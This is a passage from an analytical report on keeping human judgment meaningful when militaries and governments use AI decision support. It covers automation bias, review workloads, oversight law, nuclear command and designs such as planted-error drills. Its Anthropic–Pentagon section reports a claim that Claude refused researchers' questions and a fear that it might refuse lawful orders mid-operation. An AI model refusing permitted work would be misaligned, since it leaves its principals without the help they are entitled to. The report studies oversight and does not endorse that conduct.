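| Petrov, 1983 | False alarm of five missiles | Reported a malfunction | The duty officer's doubts worked |
| RYAN, 1980s | Indicators and a score for Soviet strength | Reported signs they didn't believe in | Officers' doubts didn't reach Moscow |
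| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Debts calculated from average income | Demanded repayment | Legal advice and tribunal decisions had no wider effect |
| Dutch benefits, 2013–2019 | Unexplained risk scores | Pursued innocent parents | Internal advice failed, and for years so did the courts |

In most of the failures, the correct information already existed. The school had a website, the Aegis computer had the airliner's altitude, and government lawyers in Canberra had written down the problem. The Patriot crews are the main exception, because they had little else to consult in the minute they had. In the other cases, connecting the person who knew with the person about to act might have helped more than a more accurate machine.

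Both successful checks came from people who could draw on more than the output itself. The officials who stopped the boarding returned to the original intelligence, and Petrov understood how the satellites worked. Two cases are too few to prove a rule, especially since the account of the boarding relies on unnamed sources and Petrov's story rests largely on his own memory.

### Counting what nobody reports

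These cases are known because something went badly wrong or nearly did, so they can't show how often AI errors get through. They leave out errors that were caught in time, such as a chatbot's false claim that an editor deleted before anyone acted on it, and errors that nobody discovered. It is therefore unclear whether the known cases make the problem look larger or smaller than it is.

Calculating an error rate also requires knowing how often people used the systems. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. The published information doesn't show whether the ship was one of many false reports or the only serious case. Even one false report per million prompts would mean tens of false reports. If the ship is the only serious case, the rate is lower than most people would expect of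 human analysts.

Studying only failures also makes it hard to establish their causes. Investigators of the Minab strike found haste, old data and missing reviews, but American forces hit more than 1,000 other targets on or about the same day, presumably after equally hasty preparation. To learn how much the haste mattered, investigators would have to compare mistaken strikes with correct ones, and strikes prepared in Maven with strikes prepared in the older way. The older way also produced errors, including the strike on the embassy in Belgrade.

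We would learn more about how common targeting mistakes are from a random sample than from further scandals. The Pentagon reported hitting 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war with Iran. If auditors picked 200 of them at random, checked what had stood at each place, and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of all the targets were mistakes. Even then, as many as 195 sites could have been wrongly chosen.

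## When a human in the loop is really deciding

After a mistaken strike, officials often point out that a person approved it. That can be true even if the person decided very little. An officer's signature looks the same whether she approved a target because she had checked it, because the software ranked it first, or because she had 60 more to get through before her shift ended.

### In, on and out of the loop

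Engineers and lawyers use three terms for a person's place in an automated process. With a human in the loop, the system can't act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself unless a person who is watching stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once it has started. For example, an air defence battery could wait for the operator to press a button before firing, fire after ten seconds unless the operator cancelled, or fire at anything that met its criteria with no way for the operator to stop it.

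People use terms like "out of the loop" loosely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) quotes the US Navy's F/A-18 manual, which says pilots should try "to remain out of the loop" during a catapult launch but monitor it closely. By the usual definitions, a pilot who watches and could take over is on the loop. During a launch, the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than even elite pilots do, and manual corrections make crashes more likely.

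Software that only gives advice leaves a person in the loop by definition, however carelessly the person uses it. The label can also become wrong without any change to the software. Suppose a headquarters sends its commander a list of targets every evening and attacks them at dawn unless he objects. The official procedure may still describe him as in the loop, but he is really on the loop, because his silence now counts as approval.

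### Why a signature proves little

An article from E-International Relations (2022) argues that a decision is the output of a process, so people can lose control of it well before anyone approves the result. It compares this to a recipe, where the cook has already chosen chilli over nutmeg by the time a diner can refuse the dish.

The article's military example is the decision point, a moment when planners expect the commander to have to choose. They list courses of action for it in advance, and during the operation the staff watch for the events that should trigger it. If software watched for those events instead, it would influence when the commander had to choose and which prepared options looked relevant. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, apply a similar argument to Israel's reported use of AI. They conclude that software that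 helps identify, select and nominate targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally.

Counting refusals can mislead, though it seems a better test than counting signatures. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects exactly 50. If he chose them at random, he would on average have stopped 2.5 of the mistakes and rejected 47.5 good targets. An inspector can't judge the review from the number of refusals without knowing which nominations were wrong.

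### Five conditions for meaningful control

Human control is meaningful if the person has enough knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome. To see what this requires, suppose the software has nominated a wrong target. The reviewer has to notice the mistake and refuse to approve the target, and her refusal has to take effect:

P(mistake stopped) = P(she notices) × P(she refuses, having noticed) × P(her refusal takes effect)

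If a human in the loop notices half the mistakes, refuses in 60 percent of those cases, and her superiors respect 90 percent of her refusals, she stops 27 of every 100 mistakes (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27). Even if she noticed every mistake, she would stop only 54.

Five conditions follow from this:

- **Understanding of the basis.** She knows whether the nomination relies on one blurred photograph or five sources, and where the software tends to fail.
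- **Evidence that didn't come through the machine.** If she checks a label against a map that draws on the same database, the two will agree even when both are wrong.
- **Time.** She can look at the evidence before the strike goes ahead.
- **Authority to refuse.** Her refusal stops the strike and doesn't end her career.
- **Answerability.** She expects to explain her decision to someone who can see what she saw, which gives her a reason to look properly.

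Many decisions made long before AI would fail this test, since generals have always relied on summaries by people they couldn't question. But each condition can be partly met, and an organisation can divide the conditions among several people. An analyst may have seen the photograph, a lawyer may know the rules and a commander may have the authority. This works only if the analyst's doubts can reach the commander in time, which didn't happen before the strike on Minab.

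People can also meet the conditions in advance, for instance when officers spend months deciding what an air defence system may fire at. The human decision is then in those limits, so an investigator should look for it there.

### A commander with a ranked list

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a system that combines intercepted conversations, satellite pictures of hidden vehicles and social media posts from nearby civilians. It gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, she asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The system warns that the available bomb has a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military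 lawyer then weigh the extra harm against the risk that the target escapes.

This is close to the best case. The commander can see the sources and the trade-off, and he can refuse. But all the sources reached him through one system, so if its estimate of civilian harm is too low, he has nothing to compare it with. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such a system might underestimate the harm because it tends to give its operators the answers they want. He can cross out the third target, but the list makes him less likely to ask whether to attack anything that night.

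A target list can be ranked correctly and still leave out something that matters to the decision, as a recent article in War on the Rocks shows. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike *could* comply with the law, and a policy adviser considers whether it *should* happen. The article describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is responsible for many deaths and whose compound is a lawful target. He is also in talks with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and he is about to leave for an unknown place. Software could estimate how likely the talks are to collapse after a strike, but someone has to decide how much they are worth. If the talks are secret, the targeting system may have no data on them, so it could have sound reasons for ranking him first without taking them into account.

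### A leader with a summary

In the border crisis, the minister might get a single page that puts the chance of attack at 0.4 and recommends a full alert. She has very different strengths and weaknesses from the commander:

| Condition | Commander with a ranked list | Minister with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the basis | Partial, since he can open the sources | Poor, since she sees mostly conclusions |
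| Evidence from outside the machine | Little, unless someone has watched the target | Available if she asks, for instance from an ambassador |
| Time | Often minutes | Usually days |
| Authority to refuse | Yes, within his orders | Yes |
| Answerability | Superiors, inquiries and sometimes courts | Parliament and voters |

The minister has more control over the decision than the commander but may know less about it. Spending a day questioning the analysts would help her a good deal, but the commander often can't get another day.

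*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) studies how AI could influence decisions to start wars. AI could do so directly, for instance if one country's automated defences retaliated against a cyberattack, or if underwater drones from two navies reacted to each other until one fired. It could also advise leaders who still made the final decision. Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", although they admit that their proposal is speculative. Governments already use AI for the intelligence work that feeds into these decisions.

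Some critics worry that leaders will mistake a language model's fluent text for careful thought, defer to it, and feel less responsible for the result. These critics also think language models only imitate understanding and judgment, which many researchers would dispute. The warning doesn't depend on that claim, because a minister who decides to go to war is responsible for that decision however well the model reasons.

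### 14.4 minutes

Suppose a headquarters gets 1,000 target nominations a day and has 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per case. If two people review every case separately, each has 7.2 minutes. If one commander must also sign all 1,000 in a 12-hour shift, he has about 43 seconds for each. The headquarters could truthfully say that every target gets 14 minutes of human review, even though the person who approves it has less than a minute.

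US forces reportedly carried out 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. War on the Rocks divides the day by 1,000 to get about 86 seconds per decision, as if one person made all the decisions in turn over the full day. But several people can work at once, and planners may have approved many of the targets before the war, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target.

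Sensible staff would also spend more time on some cases than others, which an average doesn't show. If 900 of the nominations are routine and take five minutes each, reviewers have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. Much then depends on who decides which cases are routine. If the software sorts them by its own confidence, reviewers will spend the least time on its most confident mistakes. A site that the records had listed as military for years, like the school in Minab, would probably have looked routine.

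More reviewers would help. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting process. With three stages and half an hour per review, 1,000 targets a day would take 1,500 hours of work, or 125 reviewers. That is six times as many as in the example, but far fewer than the 2,000 people in the Iraq targeting cell that Maven's supporters use for comparison. An army could staff the reviews with some of the labour it saves.

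### When every strike is lawful

If the same 20 reviewers got only 50 nominations a day, they would have nearly five hours for each. Even then, Shereshevsky's worry about lawful destruction would remain. He and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argue that faster target production erodes what they call the principle of restraint, because it brings what armies can do closer to the legal maximum.

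Reviewing strikes individually can't show whether a campaign's total harm to civilians is justified. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and lawyers apply it to one attack at a time. Suppose each strike is expected to kill one civilian, and a lawyer correctly finds each one proportionate. At 100 strikes a year, about 100 civilians die. At 50 strikes a day, about 18,250 die in a year. Even though every approval was correct, perhaps nobody asked whether the whole campaign was worth that many lives.

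One possible remedy is a stricter rule for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. Such a strike might be presumed illegal above a fixed number of civilian deaths, or allowed only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky warns that governments would have to agree on what counts as high value, and that a defender who knew the limit on deaths might place more soldiers among civilians.

He also says the argument is theoretical. Armies may not have enough bombs to strike every target they find, and a government determined to destroy a city could do so without AI. Whether these systems increased destruction in Gaza depends on what Israel would have done without them, which nobody has established. But the argument does identify a decision that a political leader should make explicitly: how much total destruction the war's aim justifies.

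### What the rules cover

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop or ban autonomous weapons. Kahn defends the wording because the right amount of human involvement varies from system to system. Critics can reply that "appropriate" lets the military judge its own compliance.

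The directive covers weapons that select or attack targets with some autonomy, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software and to name one person accountable for each strike that relies on it. The laws of war determine whether a commander may bomb a school, whatever software the army uses, so the gap concerns only how to test and supervise the software.

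The United States also led the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, counts 60 countries that have endorsed it. Its principles recognise automation bias as a problem but aren't legally binding. Erskine and Miller object that the declaration is about weapons and the conduct of war, and so overlooks the decision to go to war, though American officials have said its scope includes decision-support systems. A document from a 2024 summit in Seoul, which 61 states supported, mentions the risk that AI could make conflict more likely to begin, but it isn't binding either.

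The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight. Under Article 14, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These rules cover several of the five conditions, but they set no minimum time per case. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its oversight rules will cover a welfare office's high-risk systems but not a system an army uses only to choose targets. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

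### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference in November 2026 gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

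The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called the result a missed opportunity. In a statement during the conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it had urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, with limits on the rest. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more optimistic and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible.

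Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a system like Maven, because a person approves its targets. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on other military uses of AI, and he published a report in June 2025. So far this has produced a list of proposals but no rule for a minister who relies on an AI's summary.

### Who decides on nuclear war

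Nuclear weapons are the area where governments have come closest to agreeing on human control. In 2022, France, Britain and the United States pledged to keep nuclear decisions under human control, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. These are political promises that a later government could reverse. Horowitz's list of countries that have made such statements doesn't include Russia.

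The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and advice. But an AI could still analyse satellite data and alert an officer to incoming missiles, provided the officer passes the warning on. Erskine and Miller expect AI to significantly influence such decisions even if a person always makes the final one.

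Horowitz argues that how much risk a state takes with AI will depend on its confidence in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that has 20 missile launchers and expects 10 to survive an attack can wait for ground radar to confirm a warning. A country that expects to lose all 20 may feel it has to launch before the first missile lands, which makes automation more attractive. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter because of such fears. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders.

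AI could make such fears worse in several ways. Better surveillance might help an enemy find mobile launchers or submarines. AI might also speed up conventional war so much that leaders feared losing before they could make a considered decision. Developers would have to train AI warning systems largely on simulated data, because there have been almost no real nuclear attacks. An officer who trusted such a system too much might not question a false alarm the way Petrov did.

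Horowitz also gives reasons to think these dangers are exaggerated. Armed forces want their systems to work, and leaders want to keep control over nuclear weapons. Finding a mobile launcher isn't enough to destroy it, since it can move before the strike arrives. Faster detection might even give leaders more time to think. He says there isn't enough evidence yet to settle the matter.

He expects people's trust in the technology to change as it develops. They may trust it too much at first and too little after it has improved. The same rule, that an officer must confirm every warning, could therefore have different effects over time. Early on, the officer might approve false alarms, and years later a successor might dismiss a true one.

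### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon are in dispute over whether a supplier may limit how a military uses its AI. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to keep its products out of military contracts.

He did so under two laws. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, a federal court in California ruled in August that the designation under one law was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other.

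The Washington court needed only to find Hegseth's decision reasonable. The evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without any bad intent, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

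The designation stands for now, but Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. In a brief supporting the request, 17 former officials called the Pentagon's procedure a sham and warned that the ruling would discourage companies from building safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

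Anthropic and the Pentagon can each claim to defend human control. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would keep a person in the decision to kill. The Pentagon can reply that a model that refuses a lawful order mid-operation also overrides human judgment, and that voters elected neither the model nor the company. Anthropic's supporters can answer that a company may decide what to sell, and that the government can buy elsewhere.

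Limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons wouldn't have prevented Claude from ranking targets for a commander to approve. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic also forbids battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, the dispute affects decision support as well. Either way, a contract that forbids some uses can't ensure that an officer has enough time to check Claude's work in the permitted ones.

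### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring a human check can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people often can't do what the policies expect. The promise of a check still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt flawed systems without defending them on their merits. If a system then causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the result. Green would first require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

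Kahn agrees that "human in the loop" can create a false sense of security, but she doesn't think this removes anyone's responsibility. Armed forces already have rules for assigning responsibility when a ship runs aground, and she expects similar rules for AI. She also thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to oversee AI, because they can train their users and test their systems more strictly than most companies can. Human checks do stop some mistakes. Petrov stopped one, as did the officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship, and the West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they got.

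A signature identifies who has to answer for a decision, but an inquiry also has to find out why that person approved it. War on the Rocks cites the 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul, in which investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If software had chosen the target in a way that nobody could trace, the investigators might have learned who approved the strike but not why. Punishing an officer who had no real chance to notice the mistake would do little to prevent another.

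Green and his critics can both be right about the same system. Suppose an army's old method selects 60 wrong targets in every 1,000, and new software selects 100. The army adopts the software only because people will review every nomination, and they stop 27 percent of the mistakes, as in the earlier example. That leaves 73 wrong targets, so the promise of review has led to 13 more mistakes than the old method made. But if the army would have adopted the software anyway because it is faster, the review is a clear improvement, since it cuts the mistakes from 100 to 73.

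The United States looks closer to the second case. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy orders rapid adoption whether or not anyone has shown that human review works, so dropping the review would probably just let more mistakes through. Green's warning fits better where a promise of human control wins over a reluctant parliament or ally. Before accepting that promise, the parliament or ally could ask how many wrong recommendations the reviewers caught in tests and how much time they had to review each recommendation.

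## Institutional designs that protect human judgment

A government that wants its officials to do more than approve a machine's output has to arrange their work so that they can notice its mistakes and act on them. It can decide who does which part of a task, who writes first, which records accompany a claim and how many cases one person may approve. Armies have published few tests of such arrangements, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals and online experiments.

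### Letting the machine propose and people choose

In the border crisis, a language model could draft and criticise ten responses, and the cabinet could then use its own judgment to choose among them.

The main evidence for this division of labour is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with an AI outscored people without one by 0.64 standard deviations, but scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

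The results differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When people picked from a fixed set of answers, the combination did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did 0.19 better, but this gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

This gives some support to using models for drafts, but it raises doubts about leaving the final decision to a person. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which is the arrangement armies promise. In the experiments, it often did worse than the AI alone.

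Much depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment, people correctly identified 55 percent of hotel reviews as real or fake, an AI got 73 percent right, and people using the AI got 69 percent. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. They suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better. Only three of the experiments had fixed such a division in advance, which is too few to show a reliable gain.

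A later study of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Results were better on both comparisons in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of the task. Other features of those experiments could explain this, and the researchers treat it as something to investigate further. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the study, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

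Trials with doctors support the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials, none of which found that doctors using a language model clearly outperformed the model alone.

These experiments used questions whose answers researchers could score. Whether a needless mobilisation is worse than a missed attack can't be scored that way, so the results give a cabinet no reason to hand over that choice. But the cabinet also relies on factual answers, such as what a ship is carrying, and these may become less accurate if a person reconsiders every one after seeing the machine's version. To divide the work well, an agency has to test whether people or the software do each part better, and repeat the test when the software changes. The design can also fail before anyone chooses if all ten drafts answer the same narrow question.

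### Writing an assessment first

An analyst could write down her own estimate and reasons before the software shows its answer. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing, because they make people think when they might otherwise accept a suggestion.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and others tested three forms of it on American adults recruited online and analyzed the results of 199 of them. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three out of four cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

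| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forced reflection | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forced reflection reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people without AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. It also didn't improve overall accuracy compared with showing the explanation at once. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people who had to reflect were right about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the explanation at once. On those rough figures, forced reflection improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. A commander who fears one wrong strike more than several missed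 targets might want forced reflection even with a more accurate AI. The three forms of reflection worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that writing first is better than waiting.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which such steps worsened automation bias. It also mentions doctors who stopped paying attention to frequent alerts.

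*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 American doctors that compared seeing an AI's analysis before and after writing an answer. On difficult cases, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. Those who wrote their own answer first and then saw a synthesis of both views scored 82 percent, and doctors without AI scored 75 percent. The gap between 85 and 82 could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percent. A rule that people must always write first could therefore reduce accuracy when the model is very good, as this one was.

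The transcripts also showed influence in the other direction, from doctor to model. Doctors who wrote their own answers first then pasted them into the model, which seemed to rely on them despite being instructed to analyse the case independently. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using eight models in 21 configurations. On cases from the doctors' trial, GPT-4o shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor in 8 percent of runs when it worked alone and in 79 percent after it had seen the doctor's list. On 61 published cases, a list that omitted the right diagnosis made the models miss it more often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The increase was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for some newer models.

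The analyst's assessment should therefore stay hidden from the model, just as the model's answer stays hidden from her. A colleague can compare the two afterwards. If the model has to see her view, she can at least tell it that she is unsure. When Lopez and colleagues tested this on three models, it restored the accuracy lost because of a misleading list.

Writing their own answer before seeing the machine's took the doctors about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be chance, but a written assessment of a neighbouring state's intentions might take a day. The procedure fails if analysts write two careless lines because they know the machine's answer is coming. Even when writing first doesn't improve accuracy, it leaves a record of what staff thought before the software influenced them, which a government could use to check whether they still have ideas of their own.

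### Explanations that someone can check

A machine's explanations, which designers often hope will help people catch its mistakes, reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *AI Watchdog* summarises this finding from five studies with 731 participants. An analyst can check the software's claim that a vehicle has two launch tubes at its rear by looking at the rear of the vehicle. If the software infers an attack from the tone of 12 intercepted conversations, she may have to read all 12 to check it.

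The two meta-analyses seem to conflict. The 2024 study found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 study, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. But an explanation can raise average scores just by persuading people to follow a good system more often, including when it is wrong.

User satisfaction is a poor guide for choosing among these designs. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more, or said they would like to use it often, did worse when it was wrong. Participants also found the version with immediate explanations less complex than the ones that made them reflect. A ministry that chose software by staff preference might buy the version that helped least when the AI was wrong.

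Running a model several times is another way to expose weak advice. Lopez and colleagues gave each model the same case 20 times, along with a doctor's suggestions that could harm the patient. The models repeated 32.1 percent of the potentially fatal suggestions. When the researchers kept only the advice that appeared in more than half the runs, the share fell to 5.3 percent. The same filter would expose unstable recommendations like those in the nuclear benchmark. It takes 20 runs instead of one, and it can't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

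### Marking where a claim came from

American intelligence agencies already have rules about evidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203, revised in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions and judgments. It also assigns probability ranges to words, so "probable" means 55 to 80 percent. In the earlier example, an analyst who reported a 30 percent chance as "probable centrifuge components" would have broken this rule. Directive 206 requires analytic products to cite their sources.

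The same approach could cover AI. A note attached to each claim would record whether software had corrected the grammar, found a document or inferred the claim from it. Only an inferred claim depends on the machine's reasoning, so its note should link to the original evidence, such as the line in a ship's manifest. If the note stays with the claim when someone copies it into a briefing, the commander can also see that two reports come from the same source. He would then know to leave his estimate at 43 percent instead of raising it to 69.

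Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep logs and readable traces of the model's reasoning, and to buy systems whose traces are faithful. That would help investigators, but a model's account of its reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. The logs are better evidence of what the system received and produced.

Labels can also become useless. If nearly every report says "prepared with AI", readers will ignore the phrase, and if labelled reports move more slowly, analysts will be tempted to leave the label off. Software on a government network could attach labels automatically, but it can't mark text that somebody copies from a chatbot outside the network. The standards would also have to be consistent. Intelligence experts cited by CNN, as relayed by Hindustan Times, say the United States has no single set of standards for verifying what AI tools produce. None of the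 experiments described so far tested whether labels improve intelligence readers' decisions, and labels might make some readers reject sound reports.

### Someone whose job is to disagree

Israeli military intelligence expected no war in October 1973 and held to that view until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Afterwards it created a small office of experienced officers who argue against its own assessments and can send their papers to senior decision-makers. The office still existed in October 2023, when Hamas surprised Israel. A permanent devil's advocate can't guarantee that leaders will listen, though the office may have prevented other misjudgments.

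Experiments suggest that assigned disagreement helps, though less than sincere disagreement. David Schweiger and colleagues found in 1986 that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who sincerely held the minority view led groups to more and better solutions than an assigned devil's advocate did. People may find it easier to dismiss an argument when they know the speaker doesn't believe it.

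A minister can't order sincere disagreement, but she can look for it. If one adviser puts the chance of attack at 0.7 when everyone else says 0.1, she can ask that adviser to speak first. This makes the meeting longer and sometimes delays the decision. The practice fails if the same person always objects, because colleagues learn to wait for him to finish instead of considering what he says.

War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" that constantly tests targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. A model could examine every target on a long list and, for instance, search public sources for nearby schools. But if it wrote 15 objections to each of 1,000 targets, reading them all at one minute each would take 250 hours. A person or a program would have to select the important ones, and that selection would again determine what the commander sees.

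The critic also needs its own evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgments may agree because both rely on the same literature, datasets or assumptions. A model that checked the school in Minab only against the database that listed it as a military site would probably have found no error.

### Slowing down what can't be undone

Review time should depend on how hard a decision is to reverse, as well as on how uncertain it seems. If both seem equally uncertain, launching a missile should get more review time than issuing an alert, which a government can cancel the next morning.

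The earlier example of the ship shows why the person in charge shouldn't decide alone whether to check. Boarding an innocent ship does 30 units of harm, letting a guilty one go does 20, and the real chance of guilt is 30 percent. Suppose a two-hour look at the manifest would settle whether the ship is guilty, but give a guilty ship a one-in-ten chance of escaping. The expected harm is 0.7 × 30 = 21 from boarding at once and 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6 from checking first.

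A misleading briefing has convinced a commander that the chance of guilt is 95 percent. He calculates that checking has an expected benefit of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 and an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.9, so he would board at once. He needs the check because his confidence is misplaced, but that confidence leads him to skip it. For acts that are hard to reverse, the rule should therefore require someone to return to the original evidence, however certain everyone is.

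Caps on approvals protect the time for such checks. American law has long limited the workload of people who examine Pap smears, the slides used to detect early signs of cervical cancer. They may screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spread that many over at least eight hours, which leaves nearly five minutes per slide. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the cases judged negative. A headquarters with 1,000 target nominations a day could limit each reviewer to 40. It would need 25 reviewers, who would have 18 minutes per target in a 12-hour shift.

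A cap on approvals is easy to evade. Officers can count a batch of targets as one approval or hire reviewers who know too little to object, and managers can turn the maximum into a quota. The cap would come under the most pressure on the first day of a war, so any waiver should be on record and come from someone senior who isn't responsible for meeting the day's goal for strikes.

### Practising on planted errors

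*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. Its example is healthcare, but a targeting cell could do the same by adding a few false nominations to an exercise. Airports already run a similar test, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

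Organizations have good reason to plant errors even when their staff are careful, because people miss more of what they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. A very accurate machine's mistakes are also rare. Planted errors give reviewers more mistakes to find and show them what such mistakes look like.

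A drill measures a unit's ability to catch errors more precisely than one person's. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. If 20 reviewers together catch 240 of 400, the unit's rate is probably within about five points of 60 percent. Trainers need to count how much correct advice people reject, or an officer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. A planted target might also slip into a real operation, so drills with lethal decisions belong in exercises.

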